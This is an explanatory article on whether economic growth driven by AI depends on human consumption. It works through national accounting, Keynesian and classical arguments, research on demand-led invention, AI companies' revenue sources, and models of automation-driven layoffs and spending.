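# Does AI-driven growth depend on human consumption?

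## What does it mean to say that human consumption limits the economy?

In economics, consumption is what households spend on goods and services for their own use, such as food, rent and haircuts. It is the largest use of what most rich economies produce, and many arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy assume that production exists to serve it. On that assumption, consumption limits growth even in an economy where machines do most of the work. The machines may be able to make far more than people ever did, but somebody has to buy what they make. Once people cannot or will not buy more, growth must stop, or at least remain directed at what people want.

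The view that the economy needs humans as buyers goes back at least to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1820 that excessive saving could leave goods without customers. A remark credited to Walter Reuther, the American car workers' leader, that robots do not buy cars, expresses the same view. Others reject it. For example, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could displace people as buyers as well as workers. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, an online essay from the same year, repeats Reuther's remark and then denies that an economy needs human consumption at all.

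The claim that consumption limits the economy can be about slumps, growth over decades, or what firms choose to make. Telling these apart takes some accounting.

### Final demand and the national accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of a country's output. *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a page on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, defines it as the value of the goods and services an economy produces minus the value of those it uses up in production. The subtraction prevents double counting. Suppose a power company sells $20 of electricity to an AI company, the AI company sells a $100 subscription to a law firm, and the law firm sells a household $300 of legal advice. These sales total $420, but GDP is $300, because the price of the advice already covers the subscription, and the price of the subscription already covers the electricity.

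The electricity and the subscription are intermediate goods, which firms buy and use up in making something else. The legal advice is part of final demand, which is spending on goods that are not used up in making other goods for sale. Economists call the demand for the electricity a derived demand, because it exists only if someone wants what the electricity helps to make.

How the accounts classify a purchase depends on who buys it and how long it lasts. If the household had bought the AI subscription directly, the same service would have been final demand. The servers that run the AI model last for years, so the accounts treat them as investment, which is also final demand, even though no household will consume them. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* points out that the accounts currently record what AI systems use, such as chips, power and data centres, as business investment or intermediate goods,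 never as consumption.

Final demand has four parts, and together they equal GDP:

GDP = C + I + G + NX

The textbook chapter *National Income Accounting* calls this the "bedrock accounting equation". C is household consumption. I is private investment in buildings, equipment and software, plus any change in firms' stocks of goods. G is government purchases, such as teachers' salaries, roads and weapons. It excludes pensions and unemployment benefits, which count only when recipients spend them, as part of C. NX is net exports, or exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because C, I and G include some spending on things made abroad.

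At annual rates, US households spent $21.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2025 (FRED, *Personal Consumption Expenditures*), and GDP was $31.1 trillion (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*). Consumption was therefore a little under 68 percent of GDP, though this share is approximate because the two figures come from different rounds of revision. Private investment was 17.7 percent of GDP in 2025 (FRED, *Shares of gross domestic product*). Net exports were −2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and −2.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED. Government purchases make up the remainder.

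| Component | Share of US GDP | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 67.6% | Third quarter 2025 |
| Private investment | 17.7% | Full year 2025 |
| Government purchases | about 17% | Remainder, from the other rows |
| Net exports | −2.4% | Third quarter 2025 |

Consumption's share of GDP has barely moved in recent years. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* put it at 67.8 percent for early 2024. That figure includes some spending that shoppers don't decide on, such as medical care paid for by insurers and the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay to themselves.

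Kulveit and colleagues cite consumption's share of GDP, around 70 percent, as a sign that human desires drive most demand. The figure is a fair description of who the customers are today, but it is weaker evidence that the economy depends on them, because the share can be high in a slump and low in a boom. In the annual table of FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, consumption rose from 74 percent of US GDP in 1929 to 81.8 percent in 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression, because household spending fell more slowly than the rest of demand. By 1941 the share was down to 62.7 percent, and in 1942 it was below 54 percent, as the government bought for the war and output rose quickly.

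Consumption's share of GDP is also a poor guide to what moves GDP from one quarter to the next. Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026) reports that the June 2026 estimate put annualised first-quarter growth at 2.1 percent. Consumption makes up two thirds of GDP but contributed only 0.37 percentage points of that growth, less than a fifth, while private investment contributed 1.35. These figures cover a single quarter, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since revised growth in that quarter to 2.5 percent, according to *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page summarising its GDP releases.

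More basically, the identity cannot settle the matter because it holds by construction. If a firm makes goods that nobody buys, the accounts record the unsold stock as investment by the firm, and the two sides still match. To find out whether a lack of buyers is holding output down, we have to ask what would happen to output if there were more buyers.

### Binding constraints

If a factory can make 100 units a week but has buyers for only 80, unsold stock will pile up for a week or two before its managers cut production to 80. A new machine would not raise output, but ten more customers would raise it by ten units. If the same factory had buyers for 120, it would make 100. Ten more customers would then lengthen the queue or push up the price, and only more capacity would raise output. In both cases, output equals the smaller of capacity and demand. The smaller one is called the binding constraint,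 which means that loosening it would raise output now.

A factory's binding constraint can change even when demand stays the same. If automation raises the second factory's capacity from 100 to 1,000 while it still has buyers for 120, demand becomes the binding constraint. Much of the worry about AI and consumption is this scenario applied to a whole economy.

Unlike a single factory, a whole economy generates the income to buy its products by producing them. Every dollar a buyer pays becomes somebody's wage, profit, rent or tax receipt. National statisticians therefore measure output both by what the economy produces and by what it earns, and the two results should agree apart from measurement errors. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reported that the two US measures grew at annual rates of 4.3 and 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

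In 1803 the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued from this circularity that an economy cannot make too much of everything. People produce in order to sell and sell in order to buy, he reasoned, so whoever brings a good to market brings the means of buying another of equal value. An economy can make too many hats and too few shoes, but changing prices will then move workers from hats to shoes. Applied to automation, Say's law implies that when a machine replaces a hatter, the hatter's lost wage becomes a lower price for hats or a higher profit for the owner, so someone still has the money to buy the hats.

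In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes objected that having the power to buy is different from deciding to buy. Someone who skips dinner to save money has not ordered a dinner for next week, and no firm has to borrow the money right then and build something with it. When people together try to save more than firms want to invest, goods pile up, firms cut production and lay off staff, and incomes fall until people can no longer afford to save so much. The economy can stay in that state for years, with workers and machines idle.

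Most economists today accept something like Keynes's account of slumps and something closer to Say's for the long run, because interest rates, prices and government policy tend to bring spending back into line with capacity. They disagree about how long that takes. Consumers have no special role in Keynes's objection, because the shortage he described is one of total spending. A firm's order for machinery or a government's order for warships can fill the gap as well as a household's order for a car.

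### Three claims

The spending claim is that, if displaced workers buy less, output will go unsold and production will fall. It concerns the months and years after a shock, when a lack of demand can limit output. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60 percent of US GDP (the labour share) for over a century, and that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If household spending fell by 10 percent and nothing else changed, total spending would fall by nearly 7 percent, or somewhat less, since part of the cut would fall on imports. The actual effect depends on whether the owners of the machines, the government and foreign buyers spend more.

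The growth claim is that an economy cannot keep growing over the long run unless human consumption grows with it. A temporary slump during the transition, or the lack of one, would therefore not settle whether the claim is true. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* offers one reason the claim may have held so far that has little to do with sales: consumption made people more productive. Cars raised output in other industries mainly by moving people around, and technology in general freed people to develop more technology. If that is the mechanism, growth would stop depending on human consumption once AI systems could do the inventing. The essay presents no data for the link between consumption and productivity, so this is a hypothesis about both the past and the future.

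The steering claim is that what people buy determines which goods are produced and which technologies are developed. It concerns the composition of output, so it can be right or wrong at any level of output. People often support it with Adam Smith's remark in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that consumption is "the sole end and purpose of all production." Smith was attacking trade rules that protected producers at their customers' expense, and he meant that consumers' interests should come first. That view is compatible with a good deal of production serving some other end, and his criticism assumes that production can do so.

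No one of the claims entails another, as some invented economies show.

In a hypothetical country, mass layoffs cause a deep slump because no other buyer replaces the lost household spending for several years. The state then begins a vast programme of space exploration. Output grows for decades while households consume no more than before, and engineers in public laboratories choose what to develop. The spending claim is true of this country, but the growth and steering claims are false.

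A centrally planned economy can illustrate the growth claim on its own. The planners take every unit that the factories make, so nothing goes unsold when households buy less, and they decide which goods to produce and which research to pay for. But the work needs people, who can produce more only if they eat better, live in better housing and spend longer at school, so output stops rising if consumption does.

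The steering claim can hold by itself. Suppose the owners of automated firms spend whatever displaced workers no longer can, so total sales never fall. Household consumption stays flat for decades, but patients pay high prices for new treatments, so firms put a growing share of the economy's output into medical laboratories and equipment. Output grows through investment, and household purchases determine where that investment goes.

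These cases show only that the claims are logically separate. In practice, they may support one another. For example, a firm that expects flat sales to households may not invest, which would make the growth claim more plausible than it appears from the third economy. Separating the claims still helps in judging evidence. Evidence that spending drops after layoffs is relevant to the first claim but doesn't settle the other two. Evidence that drug companies pursue the most profitable markets is relevant to the claim about steering, but not directly to whether growth can continue. If AI systems ever became buyers on their own account, all three claims would need restating, because each is about human purchases.

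### Output and productivity

Discussions of growth often focus on productivity, which usually means output per hour of human work. This measure is informative while people do most of the work, because output per hour largely determines how much each person can consume. But as human hours approach zero, output per hour can rise without limit even if total output doesn't grow.

A plant that makes 1,000 units a day with 100 hours of labour produces 10 units per hour of labour. If robots take over all but one of those hours, labour productivity rises a hundredfold, to 1,000 units per hour, but the plant still makes 1,000 units a day. If the plant then halves its production to 500 units and needs only six minutes of labour, productivity rises again, to 5,000 units per hour. With no human labour at all, productivity measured this way is undefined.

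Economists have a broader measure, total factor productivity, which compares output with a weighted mix of labour and capital. It can still be calculated without human workers, but it measures efficiency, and an economy can grow just by adding machines, without becoming more efficient. Total output is therefore a better measure for an economy with little human labour, and it is also what the growth claim is about. However, GDP, which measures total output, values goods at what buyers pay, whoever the buyers are, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could keep rising while the activity behind it had less and less to do with human needs.

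## Do people's purchases decide which technologies get built?

The steering claim is that people's purchases direct production and invention. The case for it starts from derived demand. A mining company digs ore because a steelmaker buys it, the steelmaker buys it because a carmaker wants steel, and the carmaker wants steel because people buy cars. If people switched to bicycles, orders would fall at each step back to the mine. Invention should depend on purchases too, since a better furnace is worth developing only if steelmakers will pay for it, and what they will pay depends on how much steel they can sell.

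Replacing the workers along this chain with machines would not obviously break it. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) examines an economy in which no human takes part in production or management. McAllester compares buying to voting, because people influence what the economy makes by buying what they want. His mathematical model comes from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who published it in 1939.

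### Shadow prices

The model contains commodities and processes. A process, such as a steelworks, uses up some commodities and produces others in fixed proportions. Nature supplies a steady flow of some commodities as well. The net output of commodity i is

xᵢ = Eᵢ + Σₖ zₖ(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)

where Eᵢ is the natural supply, zₖ is the rate at which process k runs, and Outₖᵢ and Inₖᵢ are the amounts of the commodity that the process makes and uses when it runs at a rate of one. Net output cannot fall below zero, because producers cannot use more of a commodity than there is. Whatever production does not use up goes to consumers, at the price (pᵢ) at which they buy exactly the amount available. The goal is to make the total value of these goods, Σ pᵢxᵢ, as large as possible.

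Some commodities, such as engines that go straight into cars, never reach consumers and so have no market price. They have a shadow price, the amount that one more unit would add to the goal. Kantorovich's theorem connects shadow prices to market prices. A production plan cannot be improved by any small change if and only if there are shadow prices at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

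Suppose a car sells for 10 and needs one unit of steel, which needs two units of ore, and there are no other costs. The carmaker breaks even if steel costs 10. The steelmaker then breaks even if two units of ore cost 10, so ore is worth 5. This equals what ore adds to the value of what consumers get, since one more unit of ore makes half a unit of steel and then half a car, which is worth 5. If the price of a car doubles, so do the shadow prices of steel and ore.

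Shadow prices also show which processes should stay idle. Suppose a stove needs three units of ore, which cost 15 in total. If consumers will pay 12 for a stove, its maker would lose 3, so the ore should go into cars. If they will pay 18, the maker would earn 3. Six units of ore would then make two stoves worth 36 instead of three cars worth 30, so either a central planner or a profit-seeking firm would start making stoves. As stoves became more common and cars scarcer, the price of stoves would fall and the price of cars would rise until ore was worth the same in both uses.

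The example extends to invention. A furnace that made steel from one unit of ore instead of two would save 5 on every car at current prices. The reward for inventing it depends on what people pay for cars, even if no car buyer has heard of the furnace. This extension goes beyond the theorem, which takes the available processes as given. McAllester acknowledges that technology would change in practice and that an automated economy would have to keep measuring prices and adjusting production. He suggests that this adjustment could drift away from what consumers value, but does not describe how.

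McAllester assumes that the final buyers are human. He defines the purpose of the economy as maximising consumption weighted by price, because he thinks an economy run by AI should give people what they want. The mathematics works the same for any final buyer. If an army pays 10 for a tank that needs one unit of steel, steel is still worth 10 and ore 5, and the steelworks runs as it did for the car buyers. The theorem shows how value passes from the end of a supply chain back to its beginning, but it doesn't establish that the buyer at the end is a household. The model also leaves out investment and government purchases, which are a large part of final demand in any real economy.

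Even when households are the only end buyers, their purchases are an imperfect guide to what people need. McAllester points out that rich people have more influence through their purchases than poor people, whose needs are more pressing. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

### Market size and invention

Kantorovich's theorem doesn't establish whether inventors work where there is more money to be made. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the American economist Jacob Schmookler argued that they do. He thought the ability to invent was widespread and adaptable, so larger markets would attract more inventions. This was partly because larger markets offered more profit and partly because more people would run into problems that needed solving.

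*Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) describes how Schmookler tested this. Schmookler counted American patents on production equipment by the industry that would use it, and compared the counts with how much each industry invested. His sample covered up to 23 industries, including railroads and sugar, in various periods between 1936 and 1950. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents, and an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents.

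Scherer repeated the test with 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations received in 1976 and 1977. Four students, most trained in chemistry or engineering, read the patents and worked out which of 245 manufacturing industries would use each invention. The link between investment and patents was weaker than in Schmookler's sample. Investment accounted for 54 percent of the variation in equipment patents, and in another version of the analysis, 10 percent more investment went with about 7 percent more patents. For inventions of new materials, measures of demand accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation. The car and steel industries invested heavily but attracted far fewer equipment inventions than their investment predicted.

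Scherer also sorted the patents by the industry that had produced the invention. An industry's sales explained only 24 percent of the variation in its patents. When he also included the kind of technology each industry worked with, the figure rose to 81 percent. An extra million dollars of sales was associated with seven or eight times as many patents in organic chemicals and electronics as in mechanical industries. This is compatible with Schmookler's view, since he accepted that some industries had richer scientific knowledge to draw on and argued that demand determined what they used it for. But market size alone is a poor predictor of which industries produce inventions.

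Correlations like these also leave the direction of causation unclear, because an industry may invest heavily when good new machines become available. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used a change in demand that inventors could not have caused, the ageing of the American population. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how the potential market for each category changed as the baby boomers grew older. Fewer new drugs appeared for young people as that market shrank, and more appeared for the middle-aged as theirs grew.

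Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1 percent increase in the potential market for drugs led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. The same increase was associated with about 4 percent growth in the actual market, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual market size. Research also responded to changes in market size expected 10 to 20 years ahead.

*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and found a much smaller effect. It estimated that a 10 percent larger expected market leads to about 2.3 percent more new drugs, which implies that the industry needs $2.5 billion in additional revenue for each additional drug. Both estimates suggest that larger markets attract more drug research, but the earlier one is about four times as large.

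Acemoglu and Linn's own model also gives scientific difficulty a role. In simplified form, the number of new drugs per year in a category is

n = δπ − r

or zero if the result is negative. Here δ is the number of drugs discovered per dollar of research, π is the yearly profit from the best drug in the category, and r is the interest rate. Firms keep entering the race until the profit they expect from a new drug, before a rival replaces it, only just covers the cost of discovering it.

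Suppose it costs $1 billion to discover a drug, the best drug earns $300 million a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. Then n is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 new drugs a year, or one every four years. If patients spend twice as much and profit doubles, n rises to 0.55, a little more than one every two years. Halving the cost of discovery has the same effect. If no amount of research can produce a drug, δ is zero and the size of the market makes no difference.

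Research can also produce something its sponsors never intended. Acemoglu and Linn give the example of Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and angina.

In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) criticised the idea that demand governs innovation. They reviewed studies of innovation within firms and judged many of the findings invalid, largely because the researchers had counted too many different influences as demand. Every invention that sells must have met some need, so anyone who studies successful inventions will find a need behind each of them. But people needed antibiotics for centuries before anyone knew how to make them. Mowery and Rosenberg argued that both demand and supply-side influences, such as the state of technical knowledge, are crucial. Chidamber and Kon (1993) later reviewed the same dispute in *A Research Retrospective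 of Innovation Inception and Success* and found the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Acemoglu and Linn's study, because they measured demand by the ages and incomes of potential buyers. But the study covers only the drug industry, where companies are unusually able to aim research at a particular market. The drug studies are therefore good evidence that money influences which feasible technologies firms pursue, but much weaker evidence that it determines what is feasible. Firms also respond to what buyers can pay rather than what they need. Acemoglu and Linn cite work by Michael Kremer, who argued that companies do too little research on diseases such as malaria because the people who suffer from them can pay so little.

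### Buyers other than households

Households are only some of the buyers in these markets. In Schmookler's and Scherer's studies, the buyers were mostly firms buying equipment or materials. Only 7.4 percent of the inventions in Scherer's sample were for consumer goods alone, although another 34 percent had uses too general for him to assign. Even in medicine, the person taking a drug may not be the one paying for it. In an earlier version of their paper, Dubois and colleagues defined the market to include what insurers and governments were willing to spend on patients' behalf.

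Governments can change the direction of research without any change in what patients want. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Amy Finkelstein of three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1991, for example, health officials recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying for flu vaccinations. Companies responded by starting significantly more clinical trials of vaccines against the diseases concerned.

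Armies and research funders have steered technology as well. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes were the main customers for integrated circuits, the forerunners of today's computer chips. The US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, long before households could buy a connection. Households paid for much of this through their taxes, but they could not refuse to buy a missile as they could a car. Voters may influence what governments buy, but that is different from steering technology through their own purchases.

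Investors pay for technologies before anyone can buy them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its finances in October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic had $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year and $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of the year went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training new models, research and the company's own use of Claude. Such spending, which also funds new data centres, depends on a forecast of what people and firms will buy.

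A defender of the steering claim can reply that investors expect customers to repay them, and that expected sales have always guided invention. The drug companies were also responding to markets years ahead. But they could count the people who would soon reach sixty, whereas AI investors have to guess how many people will want products that do not exist yet. If investors guess wrong, customers can refuse to buy, but usually only after someone has built the technology. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they had customers for. Many went bankrupt, but other companies later used the cable to carry internet traffic.

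### Who pays for AI

Businesses account for most of the revenue of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that 74 percent came from customers who each spend more than $100,000 a year. Very few households could spend that much on AI, so businesses and other organisations must have paid at least about three quarters of the total. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the share at roughly 80 percent. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

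Consumers provided about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but by August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling shareholders that most revenue came from business customers. This account comes from 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. It adds that consumer revenue grew by 20 percent in July, so the shift happened because business revenue grew faster, by 32 percent.

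PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion for OpenAI and $17 billion for Anthropic. If businesses paid half of OpenAI's revenue and 74 percent of Anthropic's, they paid about 65 percent of the combined total. This estimate is cautious because both shares are minimums, though Anthropic's share is from the first half of the year. The OpenAI figures are also less reliable because they come from press reports. In October, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion, compared with the roughly $70 billion reported earlier.

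Households still matter directly. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS. Households also matter indirectly, because many business purchases help to serve them, as when a law firm uses its AI subscription to advise a family. If firms' use of AI were spread evenly across the American economy, very roughly two thirds of it would go into goods and services for households, in line with consumption's share of GDP. The rest would go into investment, government purchases and exports.

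AI use isn't spread evenly, and some of the chains are hard to follow. Writing software is one of the main uses of Claude. Software that a firm keeps for years counts as investment, so the chain ends with the firm. The software may eventually help the firm sell something to a household, but managers have to decide whether to pay for it before they know if it will. Some of Claude's customers are probably AI developers themselves. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and according to Mint, these likely include companies training models on Claude's answers.

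Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest, so they aren't the end buyers (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). The three companies also invest in Anthropic, which makes it harder to trace where the money comes from. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend $110 billion on Amazon's computing services. Money moving between the two companies can pay for chips and electricity without any household buying anything, at least until investors want a return.

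We can test whether a business purchase depends on households by asking what would happen if households spent their money on something else. If they stopped paying for legal advice, law firms would soon cancel their AI subscriptions, but it would make little difference to an army's purchase of the same AI system.

Anthropic's own use of Claude is an intermediate case. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 the value of this use, at customer prices, overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Much of the work goes into building the next version of Claude. In Kantorovich's terms, that work is an internal commodity whose shadow price depends on what buyers will pay for models Anthropic has not yet built. Anthropic's managers have to estimate that price when they decide how to divide computing between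 research and sales.

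## If AI replaces workers, who will buy what is produced?

Wages are a cost to the firm that pays them, but workers spend them at other firms. If many firms replace workers with AI at once, they may all lose customers. That depends on what happens to the money they used to spend on wages.

### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), published in February by the investment research firm Citrini Research, is a fictional memo to investors about this danger, dated June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to explore a neglected risk. It got so much attention that Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed it for a fall in share prices that week.

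In the story, companies start replacing office workers with AI in 2026, and at first profits and share prices rise. The layoffs then spread because firms sell to one another. The software company ServiceNow charges clients for each employee who uses its products, so when clients cut 15 percent of their staff, they cancel 15 percent of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off some of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

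Households cut back next. A product manager who earned $180,000 loses her job and makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and competition from people like her pushes down other drivers' pay. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them. Many of those laid off have savings, so their spending holds up for two or three quarters before it drops. Companies that sell to consumers then earn less and replace more workers with AI to protect their profits, which starts the cycle again.

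In the story, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row by mid-2027. Software companies default on their loans, share prices crash, and lenders begin to doubt mortgages that looked safe when issued. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the labour share has fallen from 56 to 46 percent of GDP. Commentators speak of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

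Some of the story's figures depend heavily on its other assumptions. In the story, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending, on things like holidays and restaurant meals, by 3 to 4 percent. But white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of that spending in the story, so if 2 percent of them stopped it altogether, the direct effect would be a fall of only about 1.5 percent. For spending to fall further, the laid-off workers would have to be unusually big spenders, or other people would have to cut back too.

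Flight (2026) replied to the story two days later in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written for the trading firm Citadel Securities. He argued that GDP equals total spending by definition, so output cannot surge while spending collapses. The economics newsletter Economic Forces makes a similar point about ghost GDP in its reply, *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026): if a cluster of AI chips does the work of 10,000 office workers, someone receives the revenue.

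The objection to ghost GDP is correct, but it weakens the rest of the scenario less. Real GDP falls from 2027 in the scenario, and output and spending can fall together without breaking any accounting rule, as they did in the 1930s. Before 2027, the scenario's enormous investment in data centres could keep GDP growing while consumption weakened.

The scenario gives an example of where lost wages go. A company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices.

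Consumption falls if the people who gain the $30 million spend a smaller share of each extra dollar of income on consumption than the workers who lost it would have. This share is called the propensity to consume. If the workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 50, consumption falls by $12 million. Total spending falls by the same amount unless another part of final demand rises.

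### The AI Layoff Trap

Firms might keep replacing workers even though a collapse in spending would hurt them too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers one explanation, which is that a firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings, while other firms bear most of the loss in sales when that worker spends less.

Their model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, α. A task costs w if a worker does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI into the business costs (k/2)α² per task, where k measures how difficult this is. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their old pay through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the industry's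 products by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the industry's revenue equally, so a firm bears only ℓ/N of the spending that its own layoffs destroy. Automating slightly more adds s − ℓ/N − kα to its profit, and it stops when this reaches zero:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together, they would count all of the lost spending, and the best common rate would be (s − ℓ)/k.

In the paper's illustrative case, AI costs 30 percent as much as a worker, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their pay. With a wage of 1, replacing a worker saves s = 0.70 and reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If k is also 1, the firms would do best collectively by automating 35 percent of tasks. With five firms in the industry, each bears 0.07 of the 0.35 loss and automates 63 percent. With very many firms, each bears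 almost none of the loss and automates 70 percent.

| Firms in the industry | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per task | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all choosing together | 35% | 0.061 | 24.5% |
| Two | 52.5% | 0.046 | 37% |
| Five | 63% | 0.022 | 44% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

In the last row, each firm has laid off most of its workers. It saves 0.49 per task on wages but pays 0.245 to integrate the AI and loses 0.245 in sales, so it is no richer than before.

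Foreseeing the loss of sales does not help firms avoid it. Layoffs at other firms reduce a firm's sales whatever it does, so a firm that kept its workers would only give up the savings from replacing them. An agreement to limit layoffs would not work either, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Competition makes the problem worse, and a monopolist would avoid it completely.

The clearest case has no integration costs and more lost spending than savings. Suppose each automated task saves 0.3 but removes 0.5 of spending on the industry's products. If one of five firms automates alone, it bears a fifth of the lost spending and gains 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per task. If all five automate, each loses 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per task. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can only happen if AI's advantage over workers is fairly small. If AI were free, automating a task would save the whole wage. A worker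 cannot spend more than that wage on the industry's products, so the firms could not lose by automating together.

Other prices could slow automation. Flight argues that rapid automation would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. If the cost of AI in the illustrative case rose from 0.30 to 0.50, the five firms would automate 43 percent of tasks instead of 63 percent. But the shared rate that would be best for them would also fall by 20 points, from 35 to 15 percent, so they would still automate too much. Falling wages would also reduce the savings from automation, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this can only delay the problem, not remove it once firms start to automate.

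In the model, more productive AI makes the problem worse. A firm whose AI produces more than its workers did can take sales from rivals, which gives it another reason to automate. But when every firm does the same, none gains market share.

Their preferred remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the spending that other firms lose as a result. With five firms, the tax would be 0.35 − 0.07 = 0.28, and each firm would then automate 35 percent of its tasks. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not change the automation rate, because firms would receive the extra sales whether or not they automated. A tax on profits would not change it either.

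However, the model gives less support to the spending claim than the paper's title suggests. Each firm makes the same amount however much it automates, and the price falls until everything sells. The firms lose money because they sell the same goods for less, but any buyer whose income has not fallen benefits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up wages and profits in money, misses some gains from lower prices when AI raises output. The model would produce unsold goods or a fall in production only if something were added to stop prices from falling quickly enough.

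### What owners do with the money

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this in an extension, where owners spend a share h of their profits in the industry. Each firm then behaves as if the number of firms were

N(1 − h) + h

instead of N. If the owners of the five firms spend half their profits in the industry, this number is 3, and each firm automates 58 percent of tasks. If they spend 90 percent, it is 1.4, and each firm automates 45 percent. The excess over 35 percent would disappear only if they spent everything.

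Owners of a restaurant chain are unlikely to spend most of their profits in restaurants, so a low value of h is reasonable for a single industry. But they also spend money on houses and holidays, which are other industries' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that their focus on one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers buy less from every industry. That is true, but a model of every industry would also have to include spending by owners and AI suppliers that the basic model leaves out. If we count all of this spending, including investment, h might be close to one, and most of the excess automation would disappear.

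The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out in the 1930s how profits depend on owners' spending in a whole economy. Leave out government and foreign trade for the moment. All income is either wages (W) or profits (P). All spending is workers' consumption (C₁), owners' consumption (C₂) or investment (I). Since total income equals total spending,

W + P = C₁ + C₂ + I

If workers spend all they earn, W equals C₁, which leaves

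P = C₂ + I

Owners as a group therefore earn as much as they spend on consumption and investment. This is an accounting identity, so it doesn't show which side causes the other. Kalecki argued that spending causes profits, because owners can decide how much to spend but not how much to earn.

Suppose wages are $60 billion, owners consume $20 billion and investment is $20 billion. Total sales are then $100 billion and profits are $40 billion. Firms now use AI to replace workers who earned $20 billion. If owners and investors keep spending $40 billion, sales fall to $80 billion. Profits stay at $40 billion because firms lose as much in sales as they save in wages. If owners and investors instead raise their spending to $60 billion, sales stay at $100 billion and profits rise to $60 billion.

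Kalecki's identity therefore supports part of each side's case. Firms cannot increase their total profits just by cutting wages, which is close to what happens in the last row of the table. But owners can prevent a fall in sales by spending more, and they can afford to if they all do. Still, an owner who has just seen sales drop may not want to be the first to build a new factory.

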